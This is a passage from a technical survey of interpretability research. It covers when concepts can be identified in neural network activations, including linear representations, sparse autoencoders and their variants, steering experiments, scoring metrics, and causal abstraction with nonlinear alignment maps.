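The theorems so far describe perfect predictors, however they were trained. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) that the training process also makes concepts linear. In their model, each concept is either present or absent, and each combination of concepts has its own token. A text fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token may be "king" or "queen".

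Part of their explanation again uses log-odds. If gender is independent of the other concepts, then a text that leaves gender open should give the same odds for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender. The difference vectors for these pairs then all have the same inner product with that text's embedding, so they agree in every direction that the embeddings of such texts span.

Independence is a strong assumption, but in simulations the concepts became linear without it. Jiang and colleagues explain this with texts that do fix the concept. After a text about a woman, the model should give the male token a probability of zero, which it can approach only by making the difference vector *v* longer and longer. If *w*₁ and *w*₀ are the embeddings of texts that fix the concept as present and absent, a simplified version of the loss is

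exp(−*v*·*w*₁) + exp(*v*·*w*₀).

All pairs of tokens that differ only in gender have the same *w*₁ and *w*₀, so gradient descent eventually pushes their difference vectors in the same direction.

Suppose that *w*₁ = (1, 0) and *w*₀ = (−1, 0), and that two difference vectors are initially (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training increases only the first coordinate of each. The cosine between the vectors is 0.8 when that coordinate reaches 3 and 0.98 when it reaches 10. The theorem concerns the limit of infinite training, but the gradient shrinks exponentially as the vectors grow, so reaching 10 takes over a thousand times as long as reaching 3.

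In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.997. Jiang and colleagues then compared LLaMA-2's embeddings of French and Spanish versions of sentences. The average difference between the two versions lined up better with the matching direction among the output vectors than with unrelated directions, though the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

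This account doesn't require the factors to lie on a sphere, and it explains why embeddings and output vectors align, which predictions alone cannot determine. However, its main theorem covers only a small part of the training problem, with one concept at a time. It also assumes one token per combination of concepts, which is unrealistic because 50,000 tokens can cover all combinations of only 15 concepts. Simulations that left out some combinations still produced linear representations.

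### Adding sparse coding

None of these theorems separates the factors from one another. To separate them, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, first use identifiability theory to argue that *h* is linear. They then assume that only a few of the many possible factors are present in any one input, and propose using sparse coding to recover the factors up to their order.

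The two steps make different assumptions about how many dimensions the embedding has relative to the number of factors. Klindt and colleagues expect far more factors than dimensions, so a linear *h* cannot be invertible. It can still give different embeddings to any two sufficiently sparse combinations of factors, which is enough for sparse coding. But the proof by Reizinger and colleagues requires as many dimensions as factors, so it doesn't establish linearity in the case where sparse coding would be useful.

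Klindt and colleagues tested additivity by comparing an image model's embedding of a picture of an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its embeddings of the two objects shown separately. Across ten such examples, the sum matched the embedding of the combined picture significantly better than the baseline did, while the same test on raw pixels showed no effect. But they measured the match by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so the average of the two embeddings would have scored exactly as well as their sum. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the combined picture's embedding points in the same direction as the sum than that it equals the sum.

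### Imperfect training and earlier layers

The identifiability theorems assume that training finds a global optimum with unlimited data and that the model can represent the true probabilities. The second assumption is never quite right for language, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, whereas some continuations never occur. A fixed number of embedding dimensions also limits which tables of log-odds a model can produce. Marconato and colleagues point out that two well-trained models may therefore differ from the true distribution and from each other.

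The formula also covers only the last layer, but probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. An earlier activation passes through further nonlinear layers before it affects the predictions, so the log-odds are not weighted sums of its entries, as the proof requires. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, call identifiability for intermediate layers an open problem.

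### Nearly equal predictions

Since no two trained models make exactly the same predictions, it matters whether models with nearly equal predictions have embeddings that are nearly linearly related. The answer depends on how one measures closeness. Training normally minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities *p* and the model's probabilities *q*, which is the average of log(*p*/*q*) over outputs drawn from *p*. Very unlikely outputs contribute almost nothing to this average, but they can have a large effect on the embedding.

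Suppose two classifiers are almost certain that a picture shows a truck. The first gives "car" and "horse" a probability of one in a million each, while the second gives "car" the same probability but "horse" one in a trillion. The KL divergence between them is about 0.00001, but their log-odds for "horse" differ by 13.8, and the embeddings have to reflect that difference.

Nielsen and colleagues proved this in a 2025 paper. They constructed pairs of models that give each input the same most likely label but arrange the labels' clusters of embeddings in a different order. As they increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings stayed at 0.001 or below.

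They observed something similar in two image classifiers with the same architecture and almost the same test loss. In one, the embeddings of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, and in the other between those of cars and horses. The canonical correlation between the two models' embeddings was only 0.55. The example shows that models with similar performance can have different embeddings, but not that models with nearly equal predictions can, because the KL divergence between these two was large, about 1.1. On artificial data, wider networks learned more similar embeddings, as Roeder and colleagues had also found.

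Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, identify a measure that does work. A *logit* is the product *f*(*x*)·*γ*(*y*) before the model converts it to a probability, after shifting the logits for each input so that they average zero. If *D*² is the average squared distance between the two models' lists of logits, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − *D*²/(*Mμ*),

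where *M* is the number of embedding dimensions and *μ* is the variance of the first model's logits in the *M*-th most variable direction. Similar logits therefore guarantee similar embeddings, unless some dimensions barely affect the logits.

A small KL divergence also limits *D*² if every output has a probability of at least some *τ*. In that case, *D*² is at most 4(log *τ*)²/*τ* times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, *τ* can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. To guarantee even that *D*² is below 1, the KL divergence would have to be less than about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is not realistic for language models trained in the usual way.

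The same paper shows the practical effect in *distillation*, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On photographs in 100 classes, students that minimised the KL divergence had a canonical correlation of 0.52 with their teacher, compared with 0.76 for students that matched its logits. Their accuracy was nearly the same (48% and 49%). In another experiment, the teacher had learned to encode birds' attributes, such as crest colour, as well as their species. Students that minimised the KL divergence named the species at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on their embeddings identified the attribute only slightly more often than chance. The probes identified it much more often in students that matched the logits.

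A concept can therefore be linear in one model and almost unreadable in another that performs just as well. The all-or-none theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to models with exactly the same predictions. These experiments used images and artificial data, and language models may be more consistent because of their size and the variety of text they are trained on. The similarity between the last layers of the GPT-2 models is some evidence of that. But an explanation of linear encoding would then have to include how large networks train, since low prediction error alone is not enough to produce it.

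## Tests of concept recovery in language model activations

Even when all their conditions hold, the theorems about networks trained to predict guarantee recovery of the factors only up to linear mixing. To separate concepts inside a trained language model, most researchers assume that concepts are encoded linearly and add a second assumption, usually some form of sparsity.

### Encoding differences between texts

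Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues apply sparsity to the differences between paired texts. Their *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE) encodes the difference between two embeddings instead of a single embedding. In their example, a text describing a "pretty pink round matte frame" is paired with one describing an "ugly grey round metallic frame". Of the five concepts in each text, only the opening adjective, the colour and the texture change.

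Differences also help when concepts outnumber dimensions. If an embedding is *x* = *Az*, where *z* lists the concept values, *A* then has more columns than rows and no inverse. But for a pair of texts,

Δ*x* = *A*Δ*z* = *A*_V Δ*z*_V,

where *V* is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs and *A*_V contains their columns. Concepts that never change within a pair cancel, so *A*_V can be invertible on its range even though *A* is not.

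The encoder and decoder of an SSAE are each a matrix plus an offset. Training minimises the error in reconstructing Δ*x*, subject to a limit on the average number of non-zero entries in the code. (In practice it limits the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimise.) The guarantee needs four assumptions:

1. The model encodes concepts linearly, so *x* = *Az*.
2. *A*_V loses no information, which requires at least as many dimensions as varying concepts.
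3. The shifts Δ*z*_V span every dimension, so no concept's shift is always the same weighted sum of the others.
4. The shifts are diverse. For each varying concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the other varying concepts. The sizes of the shifts must also vary continuously.

The first step of the proof leaves out the limit on the code's non-zero entries. Perfect reconstruction requires the decoder's columns to span the same space as those of *A*_V. This gives linear identifiability, meaning that the code equals *M*Δ*z*_V for some invertible matrix *M*. The second step sets the limit to the average number of concepts that change. Under assumption 4, every *M* that mixes concepts raises the code's average number of non-zero entries above this limit, so *M* can only reorder and rescale the concepts. Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector for one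 concept.

The table applies the condition on which concepts change to pairs that differ in tense, sentiment or number (singular or plural).

| What changes within a pair | Is the condition met? |
|---|---|
| Either tense or sentiment | Yes |
| Always both tense and sentiment | No |
| Either tense alone or both | No, because tense changes in every pair |
| Any two of tense, sentiment and number | Yes, although no pair isolates a concept |

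In the third row, let *t* and *s* be the shifts in tense and sentiment. The code (*t* + *s*, *s*) has one non-zero entry when only tense changes and two when both change, as does the correct code (*t*, *s*), so sparsity can't be used to tell them apart. But the decoder column for the second entry of the mixed code is the sentiment direction minus the tense direction, so steering with it would change tense as well as sentiment.

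The requirement of continuous shifts matters because without it the sparsest code can be the wrong one. Suppose each concept either stays the same or rises by exactly 1. Half of the pairs change both tense and sentiment, a quarter change only tense and a quarter only sentiment. If *t* and *s* are the changes in tense and sentiment, the correct code (*t*, *s*) has 1.5 non-zero entries on average, but the mixed code (*t* − *s*, *s*) has only 1.25, because its first entry is zero whenever both concepts change. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues mention that a weaker condition is enough, but yes-or-no concepts such as gender still need care.

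They also suggest that pairs are easy to obtain, since one can draw any two sentences from Wikipedia. But almost every concept changes in some pair of random sentences, so *V* would contain almost all concepts. If these outnumber the dimensions, the second assumption fails.

The table shows MCCs for last-layer embeddings of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for this model family.

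| Dataset | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies with gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The theory predicts the large gain for correlated concepts, since the theorem allows concepts to depend on one another. On the four realistic datasets, the SSAE's gains over Gemma Scope are small, and probes, which use labels, do better than both. On the biographies, the uncertainty in the SSAE's score (±0.21) is larger than its lead over Gemma Scope.

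SSAE steering vectors moved embeddings closer to those of the target texts than the other methods did, especially when concepts were correlated or changed together. An English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, where vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

The theorem requires the code to have exactly one entry per varying concept, but the experiments used as many entries as the embedding has dimensions. When the researchers increased the number of entries, the MCC fell substantially while steering became more accurate, which fits the theory less well than the other results. A higher MCC therefore doesn't always come with more accurate steering, even for this method.

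### Unmixing log-probabilities

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theorem that a language model's last-layer embedding is roughly a linear function of the log-probabilities of concepts. Its version of the theorem uses one log-probability for each value of each concept, rather than one for each combination of values, so twenty yes-or-no concepts need 40 log-probabilities instead of over a million.

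The method, ConCA for short, tries to undo the linear function without labels:

*ẑ* = *R*(*W*_e *x* + *b*_e), *x̂* = *W*_d *ẑ* + *b*_d.

The entries of *ẑ* are meant to be log-probabilities, and *R* is a step such as dropout or layer normalisation that reduces overfitting. An SAE typically replaces negative numbers with zero at this point, but doing so here would set every entry to zero, because log-probabilities are never positive.

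Many different codes can reconstruct the same embeddings. ICA would choose among them by assuming that concepts are independent, but the theory behind ConCA allows concepts to depend on one another in any way. ConCA instead assumes that only a few concepts are active in any given text, and it imposes this sparsity on the probabilities exp(*ẑ*) rather than on *ẑ* itself.

Suppose a text could be about sport, politics or music. A confident model might assign these probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with logarithms of −0.02, −4.6 and −4.6. A maximally uncertain model would assign each a probability of 1/3, with a logarithm of −1.1. The usual SAE penalty, the sum of absolute values, would be 9.2 for the confident model's logarithms and 3.3 for the uncertain model's, so it would favour uncertainty. This is because a logarithm of zero means that a concept is certainly present, not absent. After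 exponentiation, the confident model has one entry far from zero and the uncertain model has three, so sparsity favours confidence.

Liu, Gao and colleagues cite theorems on sparse dictionaries to argue that the solution is unique. Those theorems don't apply directly, because they cover codes whose entries are mostly zero, and the log-probabilities of absent concepts are large negative numbers. Exponentiating a code that recovers log-probabilities only up to scale and offset also doesn't give the right probabilities, since doubling a log-probability, for example, squares the probability.

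The team built 12 variants of ConCA and compared them with several types of SAE on models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They report that ConCA did better than the SAEs at matching probes trained on pairs of texts that differ in one concept, and also on a downstream task covering 113 datasets. The downstream task is the more independent test, because the comparison with probes relies on the same theory as ConCA.

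### Recovering only the concepts of interest

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, don't try to recover every factor. They assume that a smooth, invertible function, which can be arbitrarily nonlinear, generates the data from a hidden vector *z*. A basic concept is a direction *a* in the hidden space, and an input has value *b* of the concept when its hidden vector satisfies *a*·*z* = *b*. The vectors that satisfy this equation form an *affine subspace*, a flat set that need not pass through the origin. A compound concept, such as being small and dark red, imposes several of these equations.

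The learner receives a base collection of data and further collections selected for particular concepts, such as pictures of dark red objects. The selection is imprecise, as if someone had measured *a*·*z* with Gaussian noise of variance *σ*² and kept the inputs that gave the result *b*. By Bayes' rule,

log *p*_b(*x*) − log *p*(*x*) = −(*a*·*z* − *b*)²/(2*σ*²) + constant.

As in time-contrastive learning, the subtraction removes the Jacobian of the unknown function. If the collections vary enough, the remaining equations determine the value of each concept up to order, scale and offset. Rajendran and colleagues prove that *n* + 2 collections, including the base, are typically enough to recover *n* basic concepts, and expect that *n* + 1 could suffice under suitable assumptions. The number doesn't depend on the size of the hidden space. For five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space, seven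 collections should be enough, whereas methods that recover the whole space typically need about 1,000. The learner doesn't need to know which concepts each collection selects for.

In simulations with two to four concepts, a contrastive method based on the theorem had an R² of 0.94–0.99 and an MCC of 0.86–0.98. The researchers also used their framework to improve a steering method, assuming that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had already undone the nonlinear function and encoded truthfulness linearly. They did not repeat the simulation test on a language model.

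The existing method averages the differences between the model's activations for true and false answers to the same questions, then adds that average to the activations. According to the framework, this works because differences in unrelated concepts average out over enough varied examples. Rajendran and colleagues instead weighted each difference by how similar its text was to the current question. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 25.7% without steering, 28.8% with the plain average and 29.5% with the weighted one. The weighted version also changed the model's other predictions more, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.41, compared with 0.27 for the plain average. The gain is small, and the experiment does not test the recovery theorem.

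### When a sparse code is unique

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, prove an "intersection theorem" that covers many of these guarantees. Under this theorem, the recovered concepts can differ from the true ones only by a transformation that is consistent with both the method's assumptions about the distribution of concepts and its assumptions about the mixing function.

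In linear ICA, any invertible matrix can mix the concepts. If at most one concept is Gaussian, the only such matrices that keep them independent with variance 1 are those that reorder them or flip their signs.

For SAEs, suppose that at most *s* concepts are active at once. If two different codes produce the same activation, their difference has at most 2*s* non-zero entries and the dictionary maps it to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2*s* dictionary directions is linearly independent. Under that condition, the theorem implies that the dictionary itself is unique up to order and scale.

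The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet the condition for *s* = 1, since any two of them are independent. They fail it for *s* = 2, because the activation (2, 2) could come from the third concept alone or from the other two together.

Ordinary SAEs don't enforce this condition. With 50 active directions out of tens of thousands, checking it would mean testing every set of 100 directions, which is infeasible. The theorem also requires that any *s* concepts can occur together, which is doubtful for text, and that the dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly. Squires and Ravikumar note that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can extract very different concepts, so the missing guarantee matters in practice.

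### A test with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested several of these methods on text with known concepts. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each sentence for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

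For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

To make the task harder, the researchers oversampled sentences that were both positive and about science, which let them set the correlation between these two concepts anywhere from 0 to 1. All concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences. The researchers trained three types of SAE, as well as SSAEs, on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing either model. They compared the trained SAEs and SSAEs with probes, public SAEs, the raw activations and a random SAE.

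Since one number can't represent a choice among four domains, they split each concept into yes-or-no variables, one per value. For each variable, they picked the feature that correlated best with it on the training sentences, then measured that correlation on the test sentences. Using different sentences for selection and measurement guards against chance correlations, which can inflate an MCC.

Linear probes detected each value with near-perfect accuracy and performed at chance on the other concepts, so the models encoded these concepts linearly. Probes also had much higher MCCs than the unsupervised methods until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9, when the probes' scores dropped sharply. The best unsupervised methods were the SSAEs and the Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Public SAEs did about as well, even though they were trained on ordinary text.

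The SSAEs' scores stayed level up to a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts this, but the diversity condition fails when two concepts always change together, so the scores at a correlation of 1 need another explanation.

To find out why the unsupervised scores were low, the team used a set of measures called DCI-ES. The calculation starts by training a classifier to predict each concept from all the features. Let *R*ᵢⱼ be the importance of feature *i* for predicting concept *j*, scaled so that the importances for each concept add up to 1. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the same numbers rescaled to add up to 1 for each feature. With *K* concepts and *m* features, the first two measures are

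*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log_K *P*ᵢⱼ and *C*ⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ *R*ᵢⱼ log_m *R*ᵢⱼ.

- *Disentanglement* (*D*) is 1 if a feature helps predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally important for all of them.
- *Completeness* (*C*) is 1 if only one feature helps predict a concept and 0 if all features are equally important for it.
- *Informativeness* (*I*) is the accuracy with which a probe predicts the concept from the features.
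- *Explicitness* (*E*) is high if a simple probe already predicts the concept as well as a complex one.

The S stands for size, which the team did not use. The table gives *D* and *C* for three codes of two concepts. All three codes contain the full information.

| Code | *D* | *C* |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per concept | 1 | 1 |
| Ten features per concept, equally important | 1 | 0.23 |
| Two features, each equally important for both concepts | 0 | 0 |

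The SAEs resembled the second row, with high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low completeness. Probes restricted to a few features typically improved until they had about ten, and for one type of SAE they were still improving at that point. SAEs also split curved concepts over several features, but here the splitting happened even with simple categories such as tense.

### Steering one feature moved several concepts

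High disentanglement suggests that steering a feature should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its largest value in the training data. They then used probes on the last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. The *selectivity* of a feature is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes to other concepts.

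| Method | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K SAE | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering increased the intended concept, but in every case the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one. The unintended total covers seven to nine other concept values, so a selectivity of 0.29 means a typical side effect was roughly 40–50% as large as the intended effect. A few features were much more selective than average. The SSAE, the only one of the three with an identifiability guarantee, was less selective on average than the Top-K SAE.

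The side effects arose because individual features each affected several concepts, not because features interacted. Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. For SSAEs this is close to guaranteed, because both the steering and the probes act on the last layer, where everything is linear. For the SAEs, which act on a middle layer, it is an empirical finding.

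Correlation and steering test different parts of an SAE. Correlation depends on when the encoder activates a feature, whereas steering adds the feature's decoder direction. Suppose *a* is the direction for tense and *b* the direction for sentiment, and two features always have the same strength, equal to the tense value. Their decoder directions could be

*a*/2 + *b* and *a*/2 − *b*.

Together, the features reconstruct tense perfectly because their sentiment parts cancel. Each feature correlates perfectly with tense and not at all with sentiment, so its disentanglement is 1. But steering the first feature alone adds twice as much of *b* as of *a*. Low completeness can therefore produce these side effects, although the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

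Later layers may also respond to a feature in ways that its correlations don't predict. Earlier work had found that most features that detect a concept in the input don't control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated effect on the output. The intended changes became larger, but selectivity fell slightly.

The experiment covers only four categories, in sentences from one artificial grammar, and measures most effects with probes instead of generated text, so it doesn't show how often steering fails in ordinary use. But it is strong evidence against inferring selective steering from correlational scores, since that inference failed even in this simple setting.

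### More faults in the scores

Besides rewarding noise and correlated factors, the usual MCC can miss lost information because it averages only over matched pairs. *Who Guards the Guardians?* shows that a code that keeps one of ten independent factors and discards the rest scores a perfect 1. R² would be about 0.1, which reflects the loss much better. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over all the concepts.

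R² can understate how much information a code contains when some factors are redundant. If one factor is the cube of another, a flexible probe can reconstruct it, so a code that omits it still scores well. But when the omitted factor depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, the probes in the paper's tests failed to learn the relationship, and the score fell even though the code had lost no information.

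Two of the faults are directly relevant to SAEs, which have far more features than the test has concepts. The disentanglement score of a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, so a large dictionary can look disentangled partly because of its size. Size is unlikely to explain all of Mueller and colleagues' result, because the raw activations also had many more coordinates than concepts and did not score well.

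The MCC has the opposite problem, since it penalises codes that spread a factor over several coordinates. With ten coordinates per factor, the score fell to about 0.65, although the factors remained fully recoverable. An SAE that splits tense into ten features could therefore have a low MCC without losing any information about tense.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues consider the MCC unreliable once the number of coordinates exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. They recommend using far more samples than coordinates and reporting the score of a random code for comparison. Even a perfect correlational score would not show the effect of changing the activation.

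### Nonlinear ICA on language model activations

All of these language model experiments rely on a linear encoding. The SSAE assumes it directly, and ConCA assumes that embeddings are linear in log-probabilities. The theorem of Rajendran and colleagues allows nonlinear mixing, but their experiment on LLaMA does not test it. If a model stores a concept on a curve, these methods can at best recover the coordinates in which the encoding is linear, such as the sine and cosine of an angle.

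Nonlinear ICA could in principle remove this restriction, but no published study appears to apply it directly to language model activations and check whether it recovers known concepts. Perhaps the closest is *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), which models how concepts influence one another within a time step and from one step to the next. It proves identifiability and finds interpretable patterns in real activations, but it uses a linear formulation to make the computation feasible at this scale.

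Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, prove component-wise identifiability with nonlinear mixing, but they test their theory on text-to-image models. In the theory, a high-level concept such as a bicycle constrains how lower-level parts like wheels and handlebars fit together. If the links between levels are sparse enough, and some further conditions hold, the concepts can be recovered up to their order and a one-variable transformation of each. The models turn noise into an image step by step, so the researchers looked for abstract concepts in the early, noisy steps and for details in the later ones. The concepts they extracted were useful for steering the images. The approach has not been tested on text.

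Other nonlinear methods can be applied to language models but have no recovery guarantee. *From Directions to Regions* fits a mixture of local regions to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. The method did better than other unsupervised methods on benchmarks for locating and steering concepts, and often steered better than SAEs. These results show that a nonlinear description can be useful, but not that its regions correspond to concepts the model itself uses.

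*Complete or Sparse* (2026), which tries to connect sparse coding with nonlinear ICA, notes that sparse coding still has little theory beyond linear mixing. This is part of the obstacle, as is a shortage of suitable tests. *MAxBench* (2026) offers a possible starting point for testing. It contains activations for animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years, along with a random baseline, and is designed to test whether a method can recover the shape of a concept from some of its values. A good method should find a shape that also fits values it has not seen, such as animals missing from the training data. The fit to unseen values matters more than the fit to training values, because a nonlinear map flexible enough to pass through any set of points would easily fit the training values.

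## Why unrestricted nonlinear maps can make any network fit any explanation

A flexible nonlinear map can fit almost any set of activations. Interventions also check whether the output changes as predicted, but researchers often train the map to make the intervention succeed, so a flexible map can pass this check even when the explanation is wrong.

### Swapping variables between inputs

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a network computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) develops the theory as a common framework for many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and steering. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing part of its activations has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

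In one example task, the input is two pairs of symbols, and the answer is "yes" if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes *L* (whether the first two symbols match) and *R* (whether the last two match), then answers "yes" if *L* and *R* are equal. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. They copy the part of the activation that supposedly stores *L* from the source run into the base run, then run the later layers.

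If the base is AABB, both *L* and *R* are true and the answer is "yes". If the source is ABCC, its *L* is false. After the swap, the algorithm has a false *L* and a true *R*, so it answers "no", and the network should too. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

A network rarely stores a variable like *L* in a single neuron. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map* φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap one or more of the new coordinates, then apply φ⁻¹ to get an activation the network can continue from. If the network stores *L* along the direction (1, 1), for example, φ can be a rotation by 45 degrees. The usual method, *distributed alignment search*, trains φ by gradient descent to make the swaps give the algorithm's answers. Most studies allow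 only rotations or other linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

### How the map can do the network's work

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit that solves this task differently. It stores both *L* and the final answer *Y*, and it computes *Y* directly from the four symbols. It then outputs a copy of *Y* without using the stored *L*.

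If true is 1 and false is −1, then *Y* = *LR*. The alignment map φ(*L*, *Y*) = (*L*, *LY*) has *R* as its second coordinate, since *L*² = 1. For a base with *L* = *R* = 1, swapping in a false *L* gives (−1, 1). The inverse map turns this into *L* = −1 and *Y* = −1, so the circuit outputs "no", as the algorithm requires. The output never depends on the stored *L*, but the IIA is 100% for every pair of inputs because φ⁻¹ compares *L* with *R*.

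Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some invertible map like this exists for any algorithm that solves the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, as finite strings of text do.
- Every layer is *injective*, meaning that different inputs give different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
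- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

For one variable at one layer, the proof works roughly as follows:

1. Number the inputs, and let φ give the activation of input *i* the coordinates (*i*, *i*, …, *i*). Every coordinate then identifies the input, so it determines the value of any variable in any algorithm.
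2. Swap the first coordinate between base 12 and source 47, which gives (47, 12, …, 12). No input produces this combination without a swap, so φ⁻¹ is still free to send it anywhere.
3. Work out the algorithm's answer from inputs 12 and 47, and let φ⁻¹ send the combination to an unused activation at which the network gives that answer.

Step 3 never runs out of activations. The network is continuous, so if one activation clearly produces an answer, all activations in a small region around it produce the same answer. That region contains uncountably many points, and there are only countably many inputs and swaps. Sutter and colleagues then pair up the remaining points so that φ is invertible everywhere.

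The resulting map is in effect a look-up table of the algorithm's answers. The same paper proves that even transformers with random weights are injective with probability one, if we ignore rounding. The last condition is needed because swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so φ cannot correct a wrong answer in that case.

### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem does not show that gradient descent can find these maps. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on the equality task and compared rotations with nonlinear maps, which were invertible neural networks. With rotations, the IIA for *L* and *R* dropped in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer stored them in an accessible form. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with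 random weights.

A third algorithm, whose only variable is a copy of the first symbol, was much harder to fit. Its IIA stayed near 50%, even with nonlinear maps. The maps reached an IIA above 99% when trained on 1,000 examples, but with 1.28 million their IIA did not exceed 55%, even on the training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat this as a sign that the maps in the theorem are hard to learn. Their interpretation is fair for this algorithm, but the researchers did learn maps for the other two.

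The second set of experiments used the Pythia language models on *indirect object identification*. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient. After "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", the answer is "Ana". The algorithm has one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first.

Only the two larger of the four models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But nonlinear maps gave an IIA of 100% for all four sizes with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the trained versions of the two smaller models, though less accurately. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, so only experiments support these results. They are possible because the base and source in a test are almost always different inputs, which lets φ change the output.

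Sutter and colleagues then followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to perform the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Nearly perfect, apart from a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
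| Linear | Rose with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect at the end |

In five other training runs, the nonlinear maps usually succeeded again, but the researchers could not find a good map for one run. As they trained the maps, the IIA could stay low for thousands of steps and then jump.

### How this differs from the problem in nonlinear ICA

Unrestricted nonlinear ICA fails because a nonlinear map can turn any data into independent outputs. Similarly, a flexible alignment map can make almost any network count as an implementation of the chosen algorithm. Both maps are invertible, so they keep all the information and only rearrange it to meet a criterion. Meeting the criterion is therefore no evidence that the explanation is right. One network can also fit many incompatible algorithms, much as one dataset has many sets of independent factors.

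The theorems address different questions, however. In nonlinear ICA, researchers assume that certain factors generated the data and ask whether the data determines them uniquely. Sutter and colleagues start from an algorithm that a researcher has chosen and prove that a fit exists, even if the network was not following any tidy algorithm.

Testing on new inputs can expose a bad alignment map, but not a false solution in nonlinear ICA. An alignment map that is just a look-up table learned from a limited set of examples will usually fail on inputs it doesn't contain. In nonlinear ICA, a rotation whose angle depends on the radius is smooth and simple, and it keeps Gaussian factors independent in any amount of new data.

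### The older dispute about probes

Researchers had already argued about how powerful a probe should be. If a layer is injective, a sufficiently powerful probe can compute any property of the input from the activation, even if the network ignores that property or has random weights. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has learned. But linear probes alone would miss any information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

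Sutter and colleagues list several proposals from that debate. Hewitt and Liang compared each probe with one trained on random labels, Pimentel and others measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and Voita and Titov used description length, which penalises a probe that needs many bits or many examples. None of these settled the question, and many researchers turned to interventions instead. But researchers who use an alignment map to intervene still have to decide how complex φ may be, because the map contains a probe. φ reads the variable, and φ⁻¹ writes the consequences back into the activation.

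### Allowing only linear maps

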